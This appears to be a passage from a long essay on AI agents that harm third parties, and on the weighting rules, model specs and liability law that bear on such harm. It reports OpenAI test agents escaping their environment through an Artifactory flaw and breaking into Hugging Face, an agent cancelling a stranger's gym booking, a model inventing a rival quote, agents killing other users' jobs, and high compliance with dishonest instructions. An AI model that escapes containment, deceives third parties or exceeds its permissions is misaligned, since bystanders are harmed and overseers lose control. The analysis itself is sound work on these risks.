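In Gooen's terms, the agents defected, although they were arguably faithful to the goal that their training had given them. OpenAI had rewarded models during training for getting results, and it found that one training run behind the main model had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. But an employee on commission who lies to customers is also pursuing what the employer pays for, and few employers would call that loyal service.

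The classification affects what would have protected Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. Making agents behave more as OpenAI wants would therefore also have helped Hugging Face. Anthropic's customers can't expect the same benefit from agents that are more loyal to Cathedral.

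An agent might also attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise, a possibility that the title of Sophos' article raises. That would be an accident in Gooen's sense. The same intrusion, with the same loss to the bystander, could therefore count as an accident, defection or faithful service, depending on what the agent believed and what its principal would have approved.

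### A request for $100 million

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation when the company admitted responsibility. He later asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build defences against such attacks. When The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July, he had not sued, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

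The $100 million is better understood as the price of a response than as an estimate of Hugging Face's loss. After the break-in, Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and had staff working around the clock. It listed this work without giving its cost, though it could probably calculate most of it from invoices and timesheets.

Losses to Hugging Face's users are much harder to add up, because nobody invoices for them. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. If 500,000 people spent ten minutes on this and valued their time at $30 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million, or $5 each. If only 50,000 people did it, the total would fall to $250,000, but the other 450,000 would still face whatever risk the precaution was meant to remove.

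Payment in computing power adds another uncertainty. OpenAI might be able to supply computing power with a list price of $100 million for considerably less, and the recipients might prefer a smaller amount of cash. The cost to OpenAI and the benefit to Hugging Face's community could therefore both differ from $100 million and from each other.

The Next Web argues that what OpenAI owes depends on how one reads the incident. If an autonomous agent escaped on its own, the whole industry has a new problem and needs new tools, whereas if an engineer misconfigured the test environment, one company made a mistake and owes an apology. This is a reasonable way to think about who should pay for new defences, but Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines either way, and an apology wouldn't compensate it for that work.

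The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain incidents, including those that cause $100 million in damage. That threshold is only as reliable as the damage estimate, and the Hugging Face incident might meet it by one estimate but fall far short by another. The estimate might not matter, however. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. As drafted, the exemption depends on what the developer was doing, with no exception for harm to bystanders who were not part of the test.

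### Benefits to people outside the test

Security work also produces benefits that its principal may never be paid for. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software components. OpenAI reported this flaw and others to JFrog. Willison (2026) points out that the notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Every company that installs the new version is safer. Cathedral's reports to vendors presumably helped their other customers in the same way.

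Subtracting such benefits from the harm and reporting only the difference can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. A tester wants to prove that a flaw in some business software is real. Fixing it will save the software's 50,000 users $1 each. The tester can prove it by opening the live records of 1,000 people, which does each of them $5 worth of harm through lost privacy and added risk. Alternatively, the tester can spend $2,000 setting up dummy records and open those.

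| | Live records | Dummy records |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the software's users | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss to people in the records | $5,000 | $0 |
| Tester's extra cost | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total | $45,000 | $48,000 |

Using the live records saves the tester $2,000 and costs other people $5,000. The $50,000 benefit is ten times as large as the harm, but it can't justify the harm because the tester could have obtained it without causing any.

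The Hugging Face incident has the same problem on a larger scale. The agents escaped OpenAI's environment through a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory before they broke into Hugging Face, so the intrusion did not help find that flaw. JFrog's customers benefited from the discovery, but their benefit does not justify the harm to Hugging Face. The intrusion did reveal flaws in Hugging Face's own platform, which the company has since fixed. Hugging Face itself gained from that, but an invited tester could perhaps have found the same flaws without forcing it to rebuild its machines.

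Suppose dummy records are impossible, so the fix requires the harm. Testing still has a net benefit of $45,000. Even if all 1,000 people in the records also use the software, each loses $5 and gains $1. Paying them $4 each would leave none of them worse off and would take less than a tenth of the net benefit. Economists distinguish between a change whose winners compensate the losers and one whose winners only could compensate them. Someone who counts only welfare may accept testing without the payment, but someone who thinks the 1,000 people had a right to their privacy will want them to be paid or to agree first.

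A flaw that a researcher has reported protects no one until it is fixed, and in November many of Alt Security's findings had not been. Once a vendor releases a fix, customers who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before, because the fix draws attention to the flaw. An accurate total of the benefit would count only the copies that people have updated and subtract the added risk to the rest.

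### When the owner consents and the customers do not

Authorised testing starts with permission from the system's owner, normally in writing. The permission sets out which systems the testers may touch, which methods are off limits and when the work must stop. Companies that open their systems to outside researchers usually publish similar rules. They commonly tell researchers to go no further than they need to show that a flaw is real, to avoid other people's data where they can, and to report it promptly.

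Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero has generally given vendors 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has generally given them 45. In the United States, a 2022 Justice Department policy directs prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research, if it is carried out in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

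These rules assume two parties, the finder and the owner or vendor, and work less well when a test passes through several companies. Anthropic could invite researchers into its own systems, but it couldn't normally let them break into a supplier's servers. Anthropic's permission might have been enough if the software that Cathedral exploited ran on Anthropic's machines. If it ran on the vendors' machines, the vendors needed to agree as well, and disclosure afterwards doesn't replace their consent. Cathedral hasn't named the vendors, so outsiders can't tell whose machines the software ran on.

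OpenAI's position was simpler because it could agree to attacks on its own equipment, but nobody had agreed to attacks on Hugging Face or Modal's customer. The customer had left its application open, but that didn't permit an attack, just as a flaw in the gym's software didn't entitle Bird's agent to cancel a stranger's place.

The people described in a system owner's records are the hardest to accommodate. The case for letting the owner decide for them is that they gave the company their details expecting it to protect them, and security testing is part of that protection. Asking every customer first would be slow and would warn any attacker among them. Most would probably agree to the testing, since a criminal break-in would be much worse.

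But most customers may be willing to accept less than the owner allowed. A customer might be happy for a contractor under a confidentiality agreement to see an account record, but object to a startup seeing it if the startup stands to gain publicity from the results. The more care a tester takes with live data, the more plausible it is to presume that customers would agree. Cathedral and Anthropic dispute, among other things, whether Cathedral took enough care.

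Even a careful test leaves open whether to tell customers about a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure generally keeps the flaw secret for a limited time so that attackers don't learn of it. This is probably right for customers as a group, but it prevents some from protecting themselves by changing a password or moving sensitive records elsewhere. If an attacker opens a customer's records before the fix is ready, that customer has been harmed under a policy they were never asked to accept.

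## Whether agents restrain themselves for other people's sake

The people whose records a security agent opens have no say in what it does, and neither did the stranger on the gym waitlist. Unless someone stops the agent, these people depend on it to restrain itself. How much it does so depends on how much weight it gives their losses when deciding what to do.

### A weight on other people's losses

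Suppose an agent can choose among several actions. Each brings its principal some gain, G, and costs everyone else some total loss, L. The agent picks the action with the highest score:

score = G − w × L

The weight w is how much the agent counts a dollar lost by someone else, relative to a dollar gained by the principal. An agent with a w of 0 ignores other people's losses, and one with a w of 1 counts them in full. G already includes any concern the principal has for others, so w measures only the concern the agent adds.

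In the earlier scraping example, each request cost the user 1 cent and the site 4 cents. An agent that gives the site's cost weight w therefore behaves as if each request cost 1 + 4w cents.

| Weight | Requests | User's gain | Site's loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1.00 | $4.00 | −$3.00 |
| 0.25 | 25 | $0.75 | $1.00 | −$0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | $0.36 | $0.16 | +$0.20 |

Raising the weight w from 0 to 0.25 costs the user 25 cents and saves the site $3, because the agent first gives up the requests worth least to the user. Raising it further to 1 costs the user another 39 cents and saves the site only another 84 cents. Where the harm comes from doing too much of something useful, a modest weight can prevent most of it at fairly low cost to the user.

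Stuart Russell rejects both ends of the scale in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines Harriet, whose household robot is loyal only to her, which corresponds to a w of 0. She has an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general on the same evening, so the robot arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Harriet gets her dinner, but the delay harms other people.

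Russell's impartial robot has the opposite fault. Harriet comes home hungry and asks it to cook, but it leaves to help people abroad whose need is greater. It may be right about their need, but few people would buy a robot that behaved like this.

The scoring rule avoids part of this second objection because it counts only losses that the agent causes. People abroad are no worse off if the robot stays and cooks. But an agent with a w of 1 would still be a poor representative. When a buyer's agent talks the price of a bicycle down from $80 to $70, G and L both rise by $10 and the score doesn't change, so the agent has no reason to ask for a discount. w should probably be close to 0 when the seller gets a worse deal but is free to refuse it, and much higher for an injury or a cancelled booking.

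### Penalising side effects

To apply the rule, an agent has to know who will lose and how much. Earlier researchers tried to avoid that problem by penalising the agent for changing its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. The robot's designer never mentioned the vase, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot should leave alone.

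Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and compare how well it could pursue each goal after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. In simplified form:

penalty = λ × average change in the agent's ability to reach the extra goals

The number λ determines how cautious the agent is. Smashing the vase would leave the agent unable to reach any goal that needs an intact vase, so the agent would be penalized even if no one had told it that vases matter.

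The penalty only approximates harm to people. It applies to improvements as well as damage, and it measures changes in what the agent can do rather than what other people lose. Copying a stranger's medical record would probably incur little penalty, because it barely changes what the agent can do. *Be Considerate* (2022), by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, came closer to the weighting rule by rewarding an agent for leaving others able to achieve their own goals. Researchers tested these methods mainly in small simulated worlds, where they could specify who else was present and what those others wanted.

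### Limits that no gain can outweigh

A fixed limit rules out certain actions, and the agent then does the best it can for its principal with the rest. The agent in the earlier example could cancel a stranger's place in a class, which would cost the stranger $40. If w is 1, it cancels the place for a principal who gains $50. If w is 2, it does so only for a principal who gains more than $80. However high w is, a large enough gain would lead the agent to cancel, whereas a fixed limit against cancelling would hold no matter how much the principal stood to gain.

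Anthropic says it uses a few such limits in its models because they make behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but it acknowledges that rules work badly in unforeseen situations. Predictability also helps outsiders. For example, it lets a gym member rely on a booking, however badly another agent's user wants it.

Limits work poorly for small risks. The courier had a 0.1% chance of hitting a cyclist on the fast route. A ban on any action that might injure someone would rule out nearly every delivery, even by the slower route, while a ban on actions that probably will injure someone would permit the fast route. Anyone who sets a threshold between the two has to weigh the benefit of a faster delivery against the risk of injury again.

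Russell also argues that if a capable machine has a strong enough incentive to bring something about, people generally won't manage to write rules that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. For example, an agent forbidden to cancel a reservation might persuade the gym's booking assistant to cancel it. This is a reason to combine limits with a positive weight on other people's interests, so that the agent has less incentive to look for a loophole.

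### The law as a limit

The law is an obvious source of limits on agents, since it already contains thousands of them and was not written by AI companies. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal instructions at least where following them would violate a broad set of important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper also proposes placing legal duties directly on AI systems.

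"Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws" warns mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and will break the law for them. Human henchmen may refuse an order because it troubles them or they fear prison, and they may inform on their employer. A large crime usually needs many people to cooperate, so one of them may have the chance to stop it. If a principal can replace those people with agents that have no such reservations, that check is gone.

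Older proposals for building legal rules into machines usually required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. That makes many more laws usable, but the agent still has to predict how courts will interpret them, and two courts can reach opposite results, as the trial and appeals courts did in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

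A law-following agent would also cause much lawful harm. It would not have lied to a supplier about a competing offer, but it could keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, or send a website far more requests than their value justified. The proposal works best against flagrant wrongs and does less to prevent losses too small or too new for the law to have addressed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

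The two companies publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Both documents combine weighing with a few fixed limits, and neither gives a value for w.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours judgement over strict rules. It treats Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users as principals, and its standards for a good professional include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. When a request might do harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. Claude should treat instructions from anyone who isn't a principal as information, so it can consider a supplier's request to stop bargaining without having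 to obey it.

The hard constraints in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* concern catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on power grids. None of them would have protected the stranger on the waitlist, who would have had to rely on the general standard and Claude's judgement. According to its web page, the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

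OpenAI's approach used to rely more on categories. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec required models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). Models also had to control the side effects of their mistakes. Presumably, they would still have had to follow an instruction that harmed outsiders in a way the categories didn't cover.

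The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and to social and professional norms.

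"Foreseeable consequences" covers many more harms than a list of categories does. "Those affected" can include people who never used the model, but it can equally refer to the user. Anthropic's standard is clearer on this point because it names third parties and forbids deceiving them for a principal's benefit.

The change may also be smaller in practice than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He complains that several principles already dictate the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. Harm by a faithful agent is usually a difficult case, because the action that harms others also brings the user a real benefit.

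Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission by OpenAI about its released models. In the simulated vending business, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 invented a rival quote to get a cheaper soda, deceiving a third party on a principal's behalf.

### How often agents carry out dishonest instructions

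*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with people given the same kind of instructions. It used a game in which a participant rolls a die privately and reports the result, earning 1 cent for reporting a one and up to 6 cents for a six. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report on their behalf, and 975 others acted as human agents. The researchers paid the human agents to comply, so anyone who refused a dishonest instruction lost money.

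In a second game, participants earned income by sorting numbers and then had to declare it. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross. This game is the better test of concern for third parties because underreporting reduced a donation to a charity that most participants strongly supported.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, gives the rates at which agents complied with requests to cheat as much as possible.

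| Game | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Suppose 100 principals each have $10 of income and ask an agent to declare none of it. The charity loses $3.50 each time an agent complies. If agents who don't comply declare everything, the charity loses $91 with human agents and $213.50 with GPT-4.

The AI still complied when given instructions written for a person, and many people still refused instructions written for a machine, so the wording of the requests doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of fully dishonest requests in the die game, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models are old and the stakes were a few cents, so the rates are not good estimates for current agents. They do show that when an AI obeys a request that a person might have refused, other people can lose a safeguard they were relying on without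 knowing it.

The researchers also tested warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, was more effective than a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness. But such a ban is a weak protection for third parties if it depends on the user, because a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. A supplier could insert one automatically, but it would have to anticipate the particular form of cheating.

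People were much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to tell a machine explicitly to do it. In the die game, about 95% were honest when reporting for themselves, about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules, and only about 15% when they set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Telling an agent only to maximise profit resembles setting that dial to maximum profit. An agent with no concern for others will then cheat without its principal having to ask.

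The results don't show whether the agents that refused were weighing the charity's loss against the principal's gain or following a rule. An experimenter could find out by increasing the gain while keeping the loss the same. An agent that weighs the two would comply once the gain was large enough, while one that follows a rule would keep refusing.

### When every user has an agent

Agents can also harm each other's users when no one has instructed them to be dishonest. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with up to five models and 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own. In the second case, the other users are third parties to each agent, and what it gains for its own user may leave less for the others.

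In one setting, four to 16 researchers had to share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic could fit in an urgent patient only if a routine patient moved to another time. The table shows how close the groups came to the best possible result in the first two settings, and how often the clinic booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one. The separate agents could message one another.

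| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Some of the damage came from agents that interfered with other users. In the computing-budget runs, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and its judgements were not checked against people's. Runs with interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who counts only welfare might therefore prefer the agents that interfere, but a researcher whose job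 was killed without consent would still have a fair complaint.

In the clinic, agents often did too little to make room for urgent patients. When each patient had given all the facts in one call, Opus 5 agents still failed to get some urgent patients seen in time. In 75% of those cases, they had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The agents seemed to be deferring to whoever already had the slot, though the experiment does not establish the cause. Urgent patients missed deadlines while routine patients kept convenient times, so a blanket reluctance to disturb others increased the total harm.

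Better instructions largely solved the clinic's problem. The researchers told agents to book a same-day visit for every urgent patient, to act on relevant information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both new rates were higher than a single agent achieved with either model.

A fourth setting involved group orders and bookings in which one person had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. That person's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in only 47% to 67% of runs the message reached the ordering agent's working context before it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of these cases,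 compared with 46% when they were rerun without the check.

Raising w would not have helped an agent that hadn't read the message, because w multiplies a loss that the agent had recorded as zero. A single agent for the whole group avoids some of these failures because it receives everyone's requests. But rival companies would rarely trust the same agent with their plans, and people outside the group would still be third parties.

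### How an outsider could object

Third parties often know best how an agent has harmed them, so the agent or its principal could learn a lot from their objections. But before third parties can object, they have to find out that an agent acted, who was responsible for it and where to complain.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents and recorded which functions each document described clearly. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the others were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

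| Function | Documents describing it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the result | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action and get a review | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect other people, but only one clearly described a way for anyone to contest an action. That document discussed contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

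One person did most of the classification, and the sample is not a survey of products. Researchers have little reason to describe a complaints process in a paper, and a company may have one without mentioning it in its technical documentation. The count therefore shows what developers and researchers choose to write about, which is mostly what agents can do and how to debug them.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can use without seeing the agent's full records. The stranger on the gym waitlist could then have received a notice that an agent had cancelled their place, with the name of whoever was responsible and a way to get the place back. The full records would contain more than the stranger needs and might expose Bird's private messages. An agent could also pause and ask its user before taking an action that affects someone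 else, though the user may simply approve it.

### Loyalty to the user

A user might reasonably object to an agent that gives up 75 useful requests to spare a website. The user is paying for the agent and may see its concern for the site as disloyal. The weight the agent gives to the site's interests also comes from the company that trained it, so the user may suspect the company of imposing its own values.

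*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), argues that developers and deployers should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests within the delegated task. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products in ways that seriously harm the users' interests. They would also need users' consent before using the data for other purposes or letting the agent take certain high-stakes actions.

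All of this is aimed at companies that put their own profit ahead of the user. A travel agent that booked an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones would clearly be in breach. The brief does not discuss outsiders harmed by a loyal agent, and a developer earns no hidden commission when its agent holds back to avoid harming a website. But "best interests" is a broad standard, and a user who lost 25 cents because of the agent's restraint could argue that it covers that loss too.

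Professional loyalty already has limits. An American lawyer must serve the client faithfully but may not help the client commit fraud or lie to other people about important facts. Clients don't usually regard this as betrayal, partly because the same rules apply to every lawyer and clients know them in advance. The comparison is a better argument for setting fixed limits for agents than for having them give general weight to other people's interests, because a lawyer who accepted a worse settlement out of sympathy for the other side, without the client's agreement, would be disloyal.

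Concern for third parties can also be a convenient excuse. A retailer's shopping agent might visit only a few competing shops and say it was sparing their servers. This would save the competitors a small server cost, but it would also keep the retailer from losing a sale. Genasci Smith and colleagues' disclosure requirement would help, because users who know that the developer profits from an agent's restraint can be more sceptical of it.

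The objection that developers impose their values applies to any weight an agent gives strangers' interests, including zero. Training an agent to ignore strangers is also a choice, and strangers have had less opportunity than users to influence it. Taking the main limits from the law leaves the developer less discretion, because legislatures and courts set them. Beyond those limits, the developer could set a minimum weight, publish it and let users raise it.

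If users could also lower the weight an agent gives to outsiders' losses, outsiders would probably have little protection. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a person. A developer whose agents give outsiders' losses more weight than competitors' agents do may therefore lose customers, unless customers also lose something when their agents harm outsiders.

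## Who is liable when an agent harms a third party

Customers do lose something if the law makes them pay for the harm their agents cause. Legal systems have long dealt with this kind of liability, because people have always sent other people to act for them. Most of the rules below are American, and Bird's gym is in Melbourne, so applying them to the waitlist illustrates how they work but doesn't predict what an Australian court would decide.

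### Human agents and their employers

Suppose a van driver speeds to finish her employer's deliveries on time and hits a pedestrian. She has served her employer faithfully, but the pedestrian can sue her, and can usually sue the employer too.

The driver is liable because she committed a tort, a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. *The Liability of Managers and Other Agents for Their Own Actions* (Keatinge, 2015) explains that working for someone else does not excuse a tort, whether or not the employer is also liable. The agent must have breached a duty she owed directly to the person harmed. Every driver owes pedestrians such a duty, but an employee who merely does a job badly may have breached only a duty to the employer.

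Employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, though it doesn't bind them. This rule, called respondeat superior, is the most familiar form of vicarious liability. Conduct falls outside the scope of employment when the employee acts independently and doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employer is therefore liable if a delivery driver hits someone while speeding to finish her deliveries, but probably not if she hits someone while taking the van to visit a friend.

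In Gooen's terms, the employer is thus liable for harm done in faithful service but may escape liability for some defections, which is almost the reverse of what a delegation risk account records. Under the Restatement, an agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, which also limits what an employer can ask for.

Even when the agent is a person, the rule has a large gap because it covers only employees, meaning agents whose principal controls or has the right to control how they do the work. Bob the courier chooses his own route and charges by the delivery, so he is probably an independent contractor. If he hits a cyclist, Alice would generally owe nothing unless she was at fault herself, for example by hiring a courier she knew to be reckless.

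### Software has no duty to breach

Vicarious liability holds one person responsible for a wrong that another committed, and as the law stands, an AI agent can't commit one. O'Keefe points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI systems aren't persons. On this view, an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. Powell notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant.

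When a tool hurts somebody, liability depends on whether the person using it was careless or the tool was defective. Sometimes neither is true. Suppose a user chooses a well-reviewed agent and gives it sensible instructions, and its developer has tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect. The agent still cancels a stranger's booking, which a sensible human assistant would never do. If an employee had made that mistake and it amounted to a tort, the employer would be liable. When an AI agent makes it, the stranger has to find a person who was careless, and there may not be one.

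Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raised the same problem in October 2026. He warned that an agent might behave in ways that would be criminal in a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) quotes him in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* and adds that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

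Too many parties may also fit the employer's role. The preprint *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does, while agency law assumes one principal and one agent. In the gym case, Bird chose the task, but he didn't write OpenClaw or train Claude.

### Proposals for filling the gap

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) warns against applying agency law too literally. If a principal's liability depends on how closely it controls the agent, a company can reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. That means asking what each party knew about the agent, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and expertise it had.

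Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when someone should be liable. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for torts it authorised or later ratified, and for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but he doubts that liability should stop at foreseeable harm when the agents are so unpredictable. He also cautions that holding specialised agents to a higher standard, as agency law does with human experts, might lead well-resourced developers to stop making them and leave the work to smaller companies whose agents are less safe.

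Kolt's test would probably hold developers liable in most cases, who know more and have more money than the typical user. This makes victims more likely to be compensated. It does less to deter users who benefit from the harm, unless courts consider that the user could have prevented it with different instructions.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that comparing AI agents to human agents is mostly a mistake. Agency is a relationship that both sides agree to, and software can't agree to anything. The law disciplines human agents with lost pay, damages and prosecution, none of which deters software. Treating software as an independent actor could even help companies avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried this in 2024, telling a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline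 liable. Desai and Riedl want the companies behind agents to be responsible for them as they would be for other products and services.

They also expect technology to prevent much of the harm. An agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation, and sellers can control what it does with logins, payment checks and request limits. This argument is persuasive for counterparties but less so for bystanders, who have no interface of their own and depend on somebody else's. For example, the stranger on the gym waitlist lost their place because the gym's booking software accepted the cancellation.

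O'Keefe would give AI agents actual legal duties without giving them any rights. An agent could then commit a tort, and its principal could be held liable under respondeat superior. The alternative, which he calls the Fictive Approach, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He considers this workable for today's agents but expects it to work less well as agents do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves. It also can't apply laws written only for AI, because no human could break them.

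O'Keefe concedes that courts could also use the fictive version for respondeat superior. The choice matters less to the person harmed than whether someone who can pay damages is liable, since an agent can have duties but no assets. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues present the agent's own duties as a complement to the principal's liability. They think these duties matter most where that liability is weak, as in government, where immunity often protects both officials and the state from lawsuits.

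Another proposal, from *Acting with AI* (2026), would choose the liability rule according to how the user and the agent worked together. It distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Ordinary product law would govern tool use. For collaborative planning, courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional malpractice. For drift, they would look to strict product liability and to cases on employees who depart from their assigned work. The early gym bookings look like tool use or collaborative planning. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the user never asked for the removal, which would make it drift. But if the removal followed Bird's question about moving up the waitlist, it was closer to collaborative planning.

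### Negligence and Learned Hand's formula

Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law to handle. That claim matters most for negligence, because negligence depends on whether a person or company took reasonable care and doesn't require the agent to have done anything wrong.

Judge Learned Hand put the question in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

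B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

The right-hand side is the same product as in Gooen's formula, except that L includes the losses of everyone the conduct foreseeably endangers. In the courier example, P × L is the cyclist's expected loss of $50, and the second courier would have cost Alice $10 more than Bob. Since $10 is less than $50, taking the fast route was negligent by Hand's formula, although it was better for Alice financially. The formula doesn't determine who was negligent. Bob chose the route, and a court might blame Alice only if she knew about the cycle lane or pressed him to hurry.

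Judges and juries rarely do this calculation, and they seldom have numbers this good. But the formula shows that, under negligence law, a principal deciding how careful to be should count strangers' losses in full, as an agent with a w of 1 does.

Foreseeability limits whose losses a defendant is liable for. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* argues that autonomous machines disrupt tort law because tort duties depend on what people can foresee. The difficulty is real, but courts don't normally require a defendant to foresee the exact sequence of events. Suppose a user tells an agent to get them into a full class. If it is foreseeable that the agent will look for a flaw to exploit, the user need not predict which flaw it will find. Published incidents also make similar ones easier to foresee.

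A more serious obstacle to recovering many of the losses agents cause is that negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and courts are reluctant to compensate someone who has lost only money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover purely economic losses from the gas company in negligence, even though the losses were foreseeable. The court worried that there would be no sensible way to limit who could recover. A shop that loses sales because agents have slowed its website, or a gym member who misses a class, faces the same objection.

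Negligence also doesn't cover harm from risks that were reasonable to take. If the safer courier had cost $60 more instead of $10, hiring Bob would have been reasonable. The cyclist's expected loss would still be $50, and the cyclist would bear it.

### Defective products and bystanders

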